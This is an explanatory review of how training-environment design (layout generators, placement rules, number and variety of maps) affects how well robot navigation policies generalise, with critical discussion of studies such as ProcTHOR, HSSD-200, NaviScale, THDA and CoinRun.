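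The maze specialist, by contrast, failed mostly by running out of time. Across all four kinds of map, it timed out in 24.6% of attempts and collided in only 8.7%. On tile maps, it timed out in 40.7%. It had learned a driving speed that suits corridors, so when there were no walls near the goal, it kept overshooting and circling back until the episode ended. This robot needs practice stopping in open space, which adding more walls in training would not provide.

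The policy trained on all four generators had neither habit, and its collision rate stayed below 5% on every kind of map. It trained only about a quarter as much on each kind of map as the specialist did, yet it came within 0.4 percentage points of the scattered-obstacle and tile specialists on their own maps and did slightly better than the other two on theirs. Its largest lead, 1.6 points in mazes, is too small to mean much with three training seeds, but the study gives no sign that mixing the generators hurt performance. The specialists received fresh maps throughout training, so their failures came from seeing only one kind of map rather than from a shortage of maps. The last few million steps on that kind had probably taught them little.

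The table supports a narrower claim than Jestel and colleagues' conclusion that diverse training produces a policy that generalises broadly. Each specialist was tested on three kinds of map it had never seen, but the mixed policy had trained on all four kinds in the test, so its results don't show whether it would do well in a kind of layout its designers had not thought of. Checking this would require either training on three generators and testing on the fourth, repeated for each of the four, or testing the mixed policy on a fifth generator.

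### When the policy lacks information

Mazes remained difficult even for the mixed policy, which ran out of time in 19.1% of them, nearly as often as the maze specialist (22.1%). The main reason is that two mazes can look identical from a junction but require opposite turns, as with the charger and the two corridors. No amount of training would let a robot at that junction tell which maze it is in.

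In their second experiment, Jestel and colleagues gave some policies this missing information. They used A*, a standard search method, to find the shortest route on a map, and passed these policies the directions of the next five half-metre stretches. Other policies received a recurrent layer as memory, both additions, or neither. All of them trained for 100 million steps on the mixture of four generators. The team also ran a simple conventional controller that steers towards a point half a metre ahead on the A* route at a constant speed.

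| | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Corridor graphs | Tile maps | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 99.7% | 70.3% | 97.4% | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Memory | 98.7% | 81.0% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Route directions | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Memory and route directions | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.6% | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| Controller at 1 m/s | 99.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 92.5% | 96.8% |
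| Controller at 2 m/s | 83.4% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% | 24.9% |

Route directions raised the policy's success rate in mazes from 70.3% to 98.8%. Adding memory through a recurrent layer instead raised it to 81.0%, because a robot that remembers a dead end can avoid entering it twice. Memory added nothing once the policy had the route. The policies with memory were trained on half as many parallel simulations and with different batch sizes, so the recurrent layer may not account for all of the 10.7-point gain.

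All four policies in this experiment earned reward for progress along the A* route, including the two that received no directions. This did not help the policy with neither addition, which succeeded in 70.3% of mazes, compared with 76.7% for the mixed policy of the first experiment, whose reward depended on straight-line distance. The three-seed averages are too rough to show that the new reward lowered the success rate, but there is no sign that rewarding progress along the route makes up for the lack of directions.

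The conventional controller's results show how much performance depends on having the route. At 1 metre per second, it beat every learned policy that had no directions, without any training. At 2 metres per second, it crashed on most maps because it could not slow down before a bend. The learned policies could drive at up to 3 metres per second and slowed down where they had to, so those with directions reached the goal in under 8 seconds on average, about half the controller's time. The study did not include a conventional controller that adjusts its speed, which would have been a stronger baseline.

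A* needs a map. The simulator provides a perfect one, but in a real building someone has to make the map and keep it up to date. The row for memory alone is a better guide to what to expect from a robot that enters a building without a map.

### What the physical runs add

Jestel and colleagues also ran some of the policies, without further training, on a RoboMaster, a small wheeled robot that can drive sideways. They first mapped their laboratory so that the robot could work out its position from its laser scans. In an open arena with tables, traffic cones, containers and footballs, the mixed policy steered the robot to its goal, although training had included none of these objects. On a second, maze-like course, the scattered-obstacle specialist drove into the dividing wall, as it had in simulation. The mixed policy drove back into a dead end, as described earlier, and only the policy with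 memory reached the goal.

The paper describes these as individual runs and gives no success rates. They show that the simulated failures can occur on a real robot, but not how often, or whether the policies would rank the same over a hundred attempts. Neither course had moving obstacles, and the runs left out the policies with route directions, which did best in simulation.

### Which layouts belong in the mixture

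A robot's performance depends on the layouts it trained in, even when it is given a route. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues (2020) gave every policy a laser scan and six points, one metre apart, along a planned route. The policy had to follow the route through corridors and doorways without hitting walls or simulated pedestrians. Some policies trained in one simple layout and others in three, each for 200,000 steps. The tests used three larger layouts that none of the policies had trained in, labelled G, H and I here. Layout H combined the most elements, with corridors, doors, obstacles and crossings.

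| Training layouts | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Crossing | 92% | 70% | 96% |
| Corridor, door, crossing | 96% | 96% | 93.5% |
| Corridor, crossing, one other | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Corridor, door, one other | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Corridor, two others | 96% | 78% | 74% |

The last four policies each trained in three layouts, so the differences between them come from which layouts were used. The policy trained without doors or crossings succeeded in 78% of episodes in H and 74% in I, where it did worse than the policy trained only in one crossing. Crossings seem to have mattered more than doors, since leaving out the door made almost no difference when the crossing was there. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues conclude that a few simple layouts are enough for a complex building if they contain the building's elements. A designer can therefore walk through the site with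 a list of its elements (doorways, crossings, blind corners) and check that the generator produces each one. However, the table compares single training runs, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

The same researchers tested whether an accurate scan of one real place could replace the simple layouts. They trained one policy in a scanned supermarket and another in a scanned flat. The supermarket policy succeeded in 75% of episodes in the supermarket and 43% in the flat. The policy trained on the corridor, door and crossing reached 77% and 66%, without training in either place. So in the supermarket, training on three simple layouts worked about as well as training in the supermarket itself. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues interpret the results as overfitting by the policies trained on scans. That fits the supermarket policy well but the flat policy less well, which reached 84% in the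 flat and 78% in the supermarket, and dropped only in layout H, to 64%. All of these tests were in simulation.

In his Magdeburg dissertation, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) asks a similar question about warehouse robots that block each other's way. Each of four robots on a grid has to reach its own goal. Müller trained policies on different sets of layouts for the same total number of steps, then tested each policy on a production hall, a warehouse with shelves in blocks, a version of that warehouse with dead ends, and a warehouse with slanting aisles in a fishbone pattern. He used two common learning algorithms, PPO (which the Fraunhofer team also used) and IMPALA.

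| Training layouts | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Production hall | 34.3% | 47.1% |
| Production hall and fishbone warehouse | 57.9% | 61.9% |
| Production hall and three small layouts prone to deadlock | 9.7% | – |

Müller concludes that variety of structure helps a policy generalise and that difficulty alone does not. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. The fishbone warehouse is one of the four test layouts, so once it was added to training, the policy was being tested on a layout it had already seen. PPO's average success rate across the four layouts rose by 23.6 points, or 94.4 points in total. A rise from almost 0% to almost 100% in the fishbone warehouse alone could account for the entire gain.

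The low result in the last row also has a simpler explanation, which is that the policy had apparently not learned its own training layouts, perhaps because it had to divide its training steps among four of them. Its average of 9.7% over four layouts means that it succeeded in at most 39% of episodes in the production hall, where it had trained. Its result is therefore weak evidence about generalisation. Müller used one random seed per policy and calls the trends indications rather than conclusive evidence. The Fraunhofer maze specialist, which did fairly well in mazes and badly on tile maps, is stronger evidence against relying on difficulty.

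### Layouts rebuilt from a robot's own records

A designer who doesn't know what the deployment site contains can build training environments from what the robot records there. In *Learning Real-world Autonomous Navigation by Self-Supervised Environment Synthesis*, Xu, Nair and colleagues start with a policy already trained on artificial maps, record the robot's surroundings during deployment, and rebuild them in simulation for further training. The policy adjusts the settings of a conventional planner, such as its maximum speed, and the planner drives the robot. The original training maps were 300 random ones generated by a cellular automaton, a program that fills or empties each square of a grid according to its neighbours.

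The robot made 5,000 trips through 50 houses. A program cut each trip into stretches of 5 metres and rebuilt each stretch as a map of 5 by 5 metres, turned so that the start is at the bottom and the goal at the top. This gave 16,528 maps, most of them easy. As a sign of difficulty, the researchers counted how often the planner had ordered the robot to reverse, and they kept the 3,769 maps with more than 50 such commands. Training on all of those would have taken too long, so they reduced them to 100 in three ways:

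- They drew 100 maps at random.
- They sorted the maps into 20 clusters of similar ones and took five from each.
- They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network invents maps and another tries to tell them from recorded ones, and had it invent 100.

After further training on each set, the policies drove in five other houses, with 500 attempts per policy.

| Policy | Success rate | Average time |
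|---|---|---|
| Original, before further training | 71.9% | 36.3 s |
| Further training on maps drawn at random | 71.0% | 35.9 s |
| Further training on maps from clusters | 80.6% | 32.2 s |
| Further training on invented maps | 85.0% | 27.2 s |
| Invented maps only, without the original training | 74.3% | 30.4 s |

Recorded layouts alone did not help, since training on 100 difficult ones drawn at random left the success rate unchanged. The clusters may have helped by ensuring that uncommon situations were represented. It is harder to explain why the maps generated by the network did better, because the network was trained to match the same collection that the random draw sampled from, so in theory the two sets should have been similar. Xu and colleagues say only that the random maps were less efficient, and they do not mention repeating the training with other seeds, so chance may have contributed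 to the 14-point gap. Starting from the original policy clearly helped, as the same generated maps gave only 74.3% without it.

The houses were simulated too, built from scans of real ones, because the team had no access to a fleet of working robots. A real fleet's records would contain only places that the existing policy could reach, a problem the experiment only touches on. If the policy stops at every narrow door, the rooms behind those doors will be missing from the new training maps.

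### Separate experts merged into one policy

The Fraunhofer policy learned from four generators at once without doing worse on any of them. That may not work where layouts require very different movements. In *Robot Squid Game*, Raj, Das and Xiao (2026) trained a four-legged robot to get through tunnels barely wider than its body. Their generator makes tunnels with triangular, circular and half-circular cross-sections, and a fourth kind with a gap down the middle and a shelf on either side. It randomises the tunnels' dimensions and rotates some of the tunnels at random. Different shapes require different postures, so the robot might crouch in one tunnel and brace its feet on the shelves in another.

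They first trained one expert for each kind of tunnel, which took about eight hours per expert on one GPU. The experts had exact information from the simulator that a real robot would lack. The researchers then trained a student policy to imitate the experts using a depth camera and the robot's sense of its own joints. The student controlled the robot, and at each step the expert for that kind of tunnel supplied the movement it would have made. The student learned to reproduce these movements from equal numbers of examples for each kind of tunnel. Because the student was in control, it also received corrections in situations that its own mistakes had caused and that an expert would seldom get into.

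The finished student succeeded in 70% of simulated attempts, compared with 35% for a student that learned only from the expert for circular tunnels and 39% for one that trained in tunnels of fixed shape. On a physical robot, the student succeeded in seven of ten attempts in a circular tunnel, eight of ten in one with a gap, and six of ten in a triangular one with a sloping floor. Raj and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the robot covered 80% of the tunnel without being rescued. They chose tunnels at the limit of what the robot could reliably manage, so the figures can't be used to predict how it would do in an arbitrary tunnel.

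A single policy trained by reinforcement learning in all four kinds of tunnel at once did worse than the student at every level of difficulty. The single policy also lacked the student's depth camera, so its result may not mean that mixing, which had succeeded for the wheeled robot, failed here. Its inputs were roughly those of the experts, which included the height of the floor around the robot but not that of the ceiling. An expert could manage without ceiling heights because the floor indicates where the ceiling must be in a tunnel of known shape, but a policy that moves between four shapes cannot rely on this. A student that Raj and colleagues trained on floor heights alone did not generalise either, even with four experts to learn from. Adding ceiling heights to the experts' inputs made training unstable, and success fell to 19%. The comparison therefore does not show whether separate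 experts are necessary. A designer could test this by retraining the single policy on the same tunnels with the student's depth camera.

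## Arranging rooms and objects in indoor scenes

A robot that only has to avoid obstacles can treat a kitchen and a bedroom as two differently shaped spaces, but the type of room matters in object-goal navigation, where the robot is given the name of a type of object, such as a bed, and has to find one in an unfamiliar building. The bed is usually out of sight at the start, so the robot has to choose which doors to try. If its policy has learned that bedrooms often adjoin bathrooms, it can first try the door next to a bathroom and may not have to search the rest of the home. Chang, Gupta and Gupta extracted such cues from YouTube videos, and a navigation system that used them found objects in new places more efficiently.

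A policy can learn both useful and misleading rules from the same layouts. *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (2024) gives the example of a simulator in which every kitchen has a tiled floor. A policy trained there might identify kitchens by their tiles and fail to recognize one with floorboards. In the training data, "fridges are in kitchens" and "kitchens have tiles" are the same kind of regularity. They differ in how often they hold in real homes, but nobody can learn that from the simulator alone.

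### When the likelier room is farther away

A rule about where objects belong has to be fairly reliable before it is worth following. Suppose a robot in a hallway is looking for a mug. The kitchen is 10 metres away in one direction and the study 4 metres in the other, and the mug is in one of the two. If the robot doesn't find it in the first room, it drives back and on to the second. With q as the probability that the mug is in the kitchen, the average distances are:

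- kitchen first: 10q + 24(1 − q) metres
- study first: 18q + 4(1 − q) metres

The two are equal when q is 5/7, or about 71%. In general, it is better to search the farther room first if the odds that it holds the object, q/(1 − q), exceed the ratio of the farther distance to the nearer one, here 10 to 4.

As with the charger, the gain depends on the deployment homes. Starting with the kitchen saves 5.2 metres on average where 90% of mugs are in the kitchen, but adds 6 metres where mugs are equally likely to be in either room. A designer who places mugs by a rule is therefore making an assumption about where people in the deployment homes leave their mugs. Such an assumption is much safer for beds and fridges.

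### How ProcTHOR builds a house

Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, describe a layout generator that builds furnished houses from rules about rooms and objects. It works in five steps:

1. The program draws one of 16 room specifications, which people wrote by hand. One of them divides the house into a zone with a bedroom and a bathroom and another with a kitchen and a living room. Doors have to connect the rooms within each zone and the two zones with each other. Weights set the relative sizes of the rooms, so a bedroom with weight 3 and a bathroom with weight 2 get about 60% and 40% of their zone.
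2. It draws the length and width of the house in whole metres. Both usually lie within 1.5 metres of 3√n for a house with n rooms, so a four-room house measures roughly 6 by 6 metres. The program then cuts small rectangles out of the corners to vary the outline.
3. It divides the outline into zones and the zones into rooms, and adds the doors. A bathroom usually gets only one.
4. It draws materials for walls and floors, and lighting for different times of day.
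5. It furnishes the rooms from a library of 1,633 models of 108 types. Labels limit where each type can go: a sofa can be in a living room but not in a bathroom, and a fridge has to stand against a wall. Objects that belong together, such as a dining table and four chairs, come as a group. Floor-standing furniture goes in first, then windows and pictures, then small things such as cups on a counter.

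Deitke and colleagues generated 10,000 houses in an hour on a workstation with four GPUs, then used them to train a policy that took only colour images as input. In RoboTHOR, a set of simulated homes, the policy found its target object in 55.0% of episodes, compared with 47.0% for an earlier policy trained on RoboTHOR's own scenes. In HM3D, a collection of 3D scans of real homes, it succeeded in only 9.0%. Further training on other HM3D homes raised this to 53.0%.

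Real homes look different from ProcTHOR houses, and people arrange them differently. Either difference could explain why the policy failed in the scans. A designer would address the first with better furniture models and rendering, and the second with better arrangement rules.

### 122 designed homes against 10,000 generated ones

In *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023) asked whether a small number of realistic homes can replace a large number of generated ones. Their collection contains 211 simulated homes, most of which estate agents had copied from real houses with a web design tool. They trained some policies on 122 of these homes and others on the 10,000 ProcTHOR houses. Each policy received colour images, its position and heading, and one of six goals: bed, chair, sofa, television, plant or toilet. The table gives success rates averaged over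 three training runs. HM3DSem is the part of HM3D in which people have labelled the objects.

| Trained on | Tested in ProcTHOR | Tested in HSSD | Tested in HM3DSem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ProcTHOR houses | 80.72% | 31.54% | 12.53% |
| 122 HSSD homes | 9.57% | 54.81% | 19.15% |

The last column is a zero-shot test, meaning that neither policy had trained on any HM3DSem homes. The policy trained on 122 designed homes did better there than the one trained on about 80 times as many generated houses. (For MP3D, a second collection of scans, the paper's text and table give different success rates for the HSSD policy, 12.56% and 14.44%, though both are above the 8.26% of the ProcTHOR policy.)

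However, training on HSSD did not make a policy better everywhere. The first two columns show that each policy lost most of its success in the homes the other was trained on, and the HSSD policy lost more. Both had overfitted to the prior of their training homes, and the HSSD prior was closer to the scans.

To separate the effect of realism from that of the number of houses, Khanna and colleagues also trained on 122 ProcTHOR houses with floor areas distributed like those of the HSSD homes. This gave a success rate of 9.33% in HM3DSem. Training on 122 HSSD homes instead raised the rate by 9.8 percentage points, while training on 10,000 ProcTHOR houses raised it by only 3.2.

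The experiment doesn't show which kind of realism a designer should prioritize, because several kinds changed together. Images of HSSD homes are closer to images of real homes, with a distance of 65.2 from HM3D on a standard measure of image similarity, compared with 88.5 for ProcTHOR. Objects are also arranged more realistically. Khanna and colleagues counted how often pairs of object types occur within a metre of each other, and correlated the counts with those from HM3DSem. The correlation was 0.219 for HSSD and 0.083 for ProcTHOR, so neither matches real homes closely. HSSD homes also contain about 330 objects on average, compared with 75 in ProcTHOR, and have corridors between rooms and walls that meet at odd angles. Researchers could help separate these factors by moving the furniture in HSSD homes into the wrong rooms and training again. The images would keep most of their realism,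 so a drop in success would mostly reflect the arrangement.

The advantage disappeared with fine-tuning. After further training on HM3DSem's training homes, the policy that started in HSSD succeeded in 48.23% of episodes and the one that started in ProcTHOR in 48.32%. A policy trained only on HM3DSem reached 48.10%, so pre-training on either set of simulated homes barely raised the success rate. The choice of simulated homes matters for a team with no labelled scans, but probably matters little for one that already has 145 scans of the right kind of home, as Khanna and colleagues had.

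### Real floorplans filled with scanned rooms

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *NaviScale*, come closer to isolating the arrangement, because the part of their system that learns about homes never receives a camera image. The robot labels the objects in its images and marks them on an overhead map divided into 5-centimetre squares. A neural network uses this partial map to predict what the unexplored area contains, and a conventional planner drives the robot towards the most likely location of the goal. Training the network required only pairs of maps, one partial and one complete, which are much easier to make than 3D homes.

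The complete maps combine room layouts and contents from separate sources. The layouts came from 24,000 floorplans of real homes in property listings. People spent about 1,300 hours marking the rooms and labelling their types, whereas labelling the objects in 216 scanned homes of HM3DSem took more than 14,200 hours. The contents came from about 2,500 scanned rooms in HM3DSem and MP3D. For each bedroom on a floorplan, for example, the program drew a scanned bedroom at random and scaled it to fit. It drew another if the room needed scaling by a factor of more than 1.5, and it also redrew rooms when furniture blocked the way between them. Filling each floorplan eight times gave 192,000 maps.

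To make the partial maps, the program simulated a robot driving through each home. It traced lines of sight from the robot across a 79-degree field of view, up to 5 metres or the first obstacle as tall as the camera. Everything the robot could not have seen stayed blank. Success fell from 64.3% to 60.8% when the partial maps instead revealed rectangular areas along the robot's path, including areas behind walls.

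Lan and colleagues trained the same network on different sets of maps, five times each, and tested it in 20 scanned homes from HM3D.

| Training maps | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR | 55.2% | 24.0% |
| MP3D scans | 58.6% | 29.2% |
| HM3D scans | 59.6% | 29.8% |
| MP3D and HM3D scans | 61.9% | 33.7% |
| NaviScale | 64.3% | 34.8% |
| NaviScale with MP3D and HM3D scans | 64.2% | 34.8% |

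NaviScale leads the HM3D scans by 4.7 percentage points, but it also contains rooms from MP3D. A fairer comparison is with both sets of scans, which it leads by 2.4 points. This is roughly the gain from putting existing rooms into new floorplans.

The ProcTHOR row helps to interpret the HSSD experiment. With maps as input, training on ProcTHOR gave results 4.4 points lower than training on HM3D scans. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, which used camera images as input, the gap was more than 35 points. The two systems differ in many other ways, and the component that labels objects for Lan's robot had been trained on images of HM3D homes. Still, the contrast suggests that policies trained on ProcTHOR struggle in real homes mostly because of how ProcTHOR's houses look, and less because of how its rules arrange them.

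### What the network learned from room types

To test whether matching the room types mattered, Lan and colleagues repeated the training with room types assigned at random, so that a room marked as a bedroom on the floorplan might contain the fittings of a garage. Success fell from 64.3% to 44.2%, well below the result for ProcTHOR. Each room was still a real room, with chairs around its table and a television opposite its sofa, but random assignment destroyed the patterns across rooms, such as which types adjoin each other and which are large or small. A robot that searched without any predictions would be a useful baseline, because it would show whether the network learned nothing useful from the scrambled homes or learned patterns that made its searches worse.

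Even moderate labelling errors cancelled the benefit of 24,000 floorplans. When a language model assigned room types from the written descriptions on the floorplans, success was 59.4%, about the same as with HM3D scans alone. The standard method shrank rooms that were too large for the floorplan. Cropping them instead lowered success to 59.8%, perhaps because it removed objects and the context around them.

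A designer with a fixed number of maps to build can create new floorplans or refill existing ones. For example, 24,000 maps could consist of 24,000 floorplans filled once or 1,500 filled sixteen times. Lan and colleagues found that new floorplans generally gave better results, and that the advantage grew with the number of maps. When all 24,000 floorplans were used, increasing the number of fillings per floorplan from eight to sixteen made no difference.

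Their explanation is that a robot can inspect most of the room it is in by turning its camera or moving a few steps, so predicting that room's contents saves little effort. To inspect another room, it has to find the door, drive there and perhaps back. Predicting the contents of unseen rooms therefore saves more effort, and a network learns to do this from many different floorplans.

The fixed set of scanned rooms may also explain the result. The 192,000 maps contain 2.4 million rooms, so each scanned room appears about a thousand times on average, and there were only 16 scanned garages. Refilling a floorplan therefore reshuffles rooms that already appear many times in the training data. The experiment did not test how much a larger collection of rooms would help, so the result supports collecting floorplans over reshuffling their contents, but not over scanning new rooms.

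The test homes also came from the same two collections, HM3D and MP3D, as the scanned training rooms. No test home was used in training, so the network could not have memorised the answers. But it had learned from homes that the same projects had selected, scanned and labelled, an advantage that ProcTHOR did not have. The floorplans are mostly North American. High success in these tests does not show that the network works in unusual homes, such as a studio flat with the bed beside the cooker, and the 32 trials on a physical robot, in one home and one office, are too few to show this either.

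### Training on objects in arbitrary places

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *THDA* (Treasure Hunt Data Augmentation), Maksymets, Cartillier and colleagues (2021) improved object search by putting objects where they don't belong. Their initial policy found its goal in 94% of episodes in its training buildings but 8% in new ones. The robot had trained in 61 scanned buildings, starting from a different place each time, but the beds and toilets never moved. In one training episode it drove to a toilet several rooms away by nearly the shortest path, without searching, apparently because it had memorised where the toilets were.

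To make memorising harder, the team first replaced the colour images with depth images and a mask marking any visible object of the goal type, which left the policy fewer details for recognising a building. They also replaced the reward, which had favoured the shortest path from the start, with one that encouraged the robot to explore until it saw the goal and then approach it. Together, these changes raised success in new buildings to 20.0%.

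For the treasure hunt, the program scattered scanned household objects, such as mugs and pliers, over the free floor of the training buildings. It enlarged them to five times their normal size to bring them closer to the scale of furniture. Each episode had up to five types of object, each in up to three places, and the robot had to find one of the types. After 56 million steps of treasure hunting, the policy trained on the original goals for another 11 million.

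| Training | Success in new buildings |
|---|---|
| Original goals only | 20.0% |
| Scattered objects only | 11.4% |
| Scattered objects, then original goals | 28.4% |

Scattering the objects probably caused the gain by forcing the policy to learn how to search. When Maksymets and colleagues scattered the same types of object in new buildings, the policy's SPL was 0.41, close to the 0.45 it had reached in training. Longer training does not explain the gain, since the policy trained only on the original goals had up to 150 million steps.

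The experiment provides only limited evidence against structure, because the walls and furniture stayed as they were in the real buildings and only the goals moved. The best policy finished its training with goals in their natural places. The policy trained only on scattered objects did worst, though it was also at a disadvantage because it had never practised finding chairs or beds.

The study also leaves open whether the objects had to be placed arbitrarily to produce the gain. Scattering them gave the policy many more combinations of start and goal, but so would a program that put mugs only in kitchens and pliers only in garages, in different spots each time. Training on such placements for the same number of steps would show how much of the gain came from ignoring where objects usually belong and how much from having more goals.

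*iGibson 1.0* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that can replace any table in its 15 homes with another model of table and change the materials of objects. The tables stay in the same places, so a policy can still memorise their positions. These changes vary the appearance of the homes without creating new layouts.

### Cars on roads and cars anywhere

The clearest comparison of rule-based and uniform placement comes from computer vision. Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, trained a network to find cars in photographs using only computer-generated images. In one set, a program placed cars and other objects uniformly at random in front of unrelated background pictures. In the other, it placed them by context. It drew a scenario s, such as a suburban four-lane road with a pavement, then general settings g, such as the road's curvature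 and the time of day. From these it built strips c for lanes, pavements and roadsides, and put objects o on the strips: cars in lanes, pedestrians on pavements, houses at the roadside. The probability of a scene is then

p(s) · p(g | s) · Π p(cᵢ | g) · Π p(oⱼ | cᵢ)

The last factor contains the structure, because it makes an object's position depend on the strip it belongs to. Uniform placement has no such dependence.

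Each set had 25,000 images. Prakash and colleagues tested the networks on 7,500 real photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset. They report average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a network finds more cars with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if the box the network draws closely matches the true one.

| Training images | Easy cars | Easy and moderate | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
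| Uniform placement | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Copies of KITTI streets | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Placement by context | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Placement by context scored 20.6 points higher than placement without it on the easy cars and 28.2 points higher on all cars, which include small and half-hidden ones. A large car in the foreground is recognisable on its own, but a few grey pixels might be a car or a dustbin, and knowing that they are on a road helps to tell which. Context helps most where direct evidence is weakest, as with the robot that cannot see into the next room. More images did not make up for missing context. On a smaller set of photographs, 1,000 images with context gave a score of 43.7 on all cars, while 100,000 without it gave 25.6.

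The two sets differed in texture as well as placement, because the uniform images had random pictures pasted onto the cars. When Prakash and colleagues changed only the surroundings in their structured images, replacing the roads, trees and other scenery with random backgrounds, the score still fell, which supports their explanation. However, the score fell most when they stopped varying the colour saturation at random.

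The rules needed exceptions. When one variant required every car to be within a lane, the network became worse at finding parked cars and cars on side streets. The 21,000 images in the second row of the table went further and reproduced particular streets from KITTI itself, but the network trained on them scored lower than the one trained on more varied, invented streets. The policy that Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues trained in a scanned supermarket had a similar weakness.

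### Which placement rules to keep

Rules for placing objects should help under three conditions. The goal must be hard to see from the robot's position, since otherwise the robot can just look for it. The rule must hold in most of the deployment homes, by a large enough margin to justify the extra driving. Training must also include enough different layouts that the policy learns the rule instead of memorizing positions. NaviScale meets all three conditions in its own tests. Randomizing the room types made it perform worse because its network only predicts where things are, and the randomization removed most of the information it could use to do so.

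Arbitrary placement works better when the training set lets a policy succeed without searching, or when the objects have no usual place. With 61 buildings and goals that never move, a policy can do well in training without learning either the placement rules or how to search, and scattering the objects forces it to search. Scattering also suits objects that turn up anywhere, such as keys, toys or a tool someone put down. A rule for placing them would save the robot a little driving at best, and could send it to the wrong end of the house first.

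The evidence for arranging scenes by rules comes mainly from ordinary homes and streets, where the rules usually hold. None of the comparisons above measured how much performance drops in a home that breaks them. By analogy with the charger that was always on the left, the drop should be largest where training contained no exceptions. In ProcTHOR, the labels that keep sofas out of bathrooms apply to all 10,000 houses, so a policy trained there never has to look for a sofa in a bathroom.

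In a generator such as ProcTHOR, placement labels belong to individual types of object, so a designer can decide how strict the rule should be for each type. The rule for fridges can stay strict, while mugs could appear mostly in the kitchen and sometimes on desks, bedside tables and windowsills. A survey of the homes where the robot will work could supply the proportions. Without a survey, guessing too many exceptions is safer than allowing none.

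## Setting the number of layouts and the range of variation

A designer using a layout generator has to choose how many distinct layouts the policy will train on and how widely each feature will vary. These are separate settings. A generator could produce a million maps whose corridors are all one metre wide, or ten maps with corridors between half a metre and three metres wide. A policy trained on the million maps would get no practice in narrower corridors, while one trained on the ten would get some but could memorise the maps.

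### How many mazes an agent can memorise

As mentioned earlier, agents could memorise a thousand small mazes in which random labels made objects good or bad. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on mazes where only some labels were wrong, which left a rule to learn as well as exceptions to memorise. A program swapped each object's label with a fixed probability, and kept the same swaps whenever a maze came up again. The new mazes used for testing had no swapped labels. These are average scores for the three best agents of one type in the simplest mazes, where a perfect score is 2.1:

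| Training mazes | 20% swapped: training | 20% swapped: new mazes | 50% swapped: training | 50% swapped: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With 20% of labels swapped, increasing the number of training mazes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the training score and raised the score on new mazes. This is probably because each extra maze adds exceptions to memorise, while the rule stays the same and the network gets more practice at it. A larger network trained on the same 10,000 mazes scored 1.8 in training and 1.7 on new mazes, so its extra capacity to memorise did not stop it from learning the rule.

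Adding random disturbances to a maze does not replace training and testing on new mazes. Zhang and colleagues started the agent in random places and, a quarter of the time, made it repeat its previous action instead of the one it had chosen. Agents trained this way still memorised small sets of randomly labelled mazes almost perfectly. Agents that failed in new mazes also scored well in disturbed versions of their training mazes, so the disturbances did not work as a test for memorisation. A robot may therefore have memorised a familiar building even if it copes with a push or an unusual starting point there.

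### How many layouts close the gap

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how performance on new layouts improves with the number of training layouts. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character has to cross a level from the far left to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. Each CoinRun agent played about two million episodes, so an agent trained on 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, while an agent with unlimited levels almost never saw the same level twice. They also tested agents in mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, where the agent saw only the 9 by 9 squares around it.

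The table shows the percentage of new CoinRun levels that agents solved. Some agents used a neural network with three image-processing layers, and others used a deeper one.

| Training levels | CoinRun, three layers | CoinRun, deeper network | Mazes, deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 66.6% | – |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 95.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 97.8% | 87.5% |
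| 64,000 | – | – | 97.7% |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1% |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 98.3% | 99.4% |

After training on 100 levels, the deeper network solved 99.4% of them but only about 66% of new ones. This gap of about 33 percentage points shrank to 1.8 with 4,000 training levels and 0.3 with 16,000. In the mazes, the gap didn't close until there were about 128,000 training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think generalising is harder in mazes because the agent has to remember where it has been.

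The choice of network can matter as much as the number of levels. After training on 4,000 levels, the deeper network did better on new levels than the three-layer network did after training on an unlimited supply. In tests with 500 levels, several standard methods against overfitting also helped, and adding randomness to the agent's actions helped most. This is compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, because randomness can favour learning a rule when there is one, even if it doesn't prevent memorisation when there is no rule to learn.

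A designer whose generator makes layouts with almost no time or work can use a new one for every episode and doesn't have to choose a number. The number matters when layouts take a lot of time or money to make, as with scanned homes or hand-built scenes. The CoinRun figures are a poor guide to how many of those layouts a robot needs. OpenAI's post on the CoinRun experiments, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, lists how the number of levels required depends on an environment's complexity as a question for future research.

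Some direct evidence for robots comes from *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which trained policies to drive a simulated wheeled robot through tight obstacle courses. Success on 50 unseen maps rose from 43% to 74% as the number of training maps increased from 5 to 250. Policies succeeded about 80% of the time on maps from the training set, so a gap of about 5 percentage points remained. Even if more maps closed this gap, the policy would still fail on about a fifth of the courses, including ones it had practised on.

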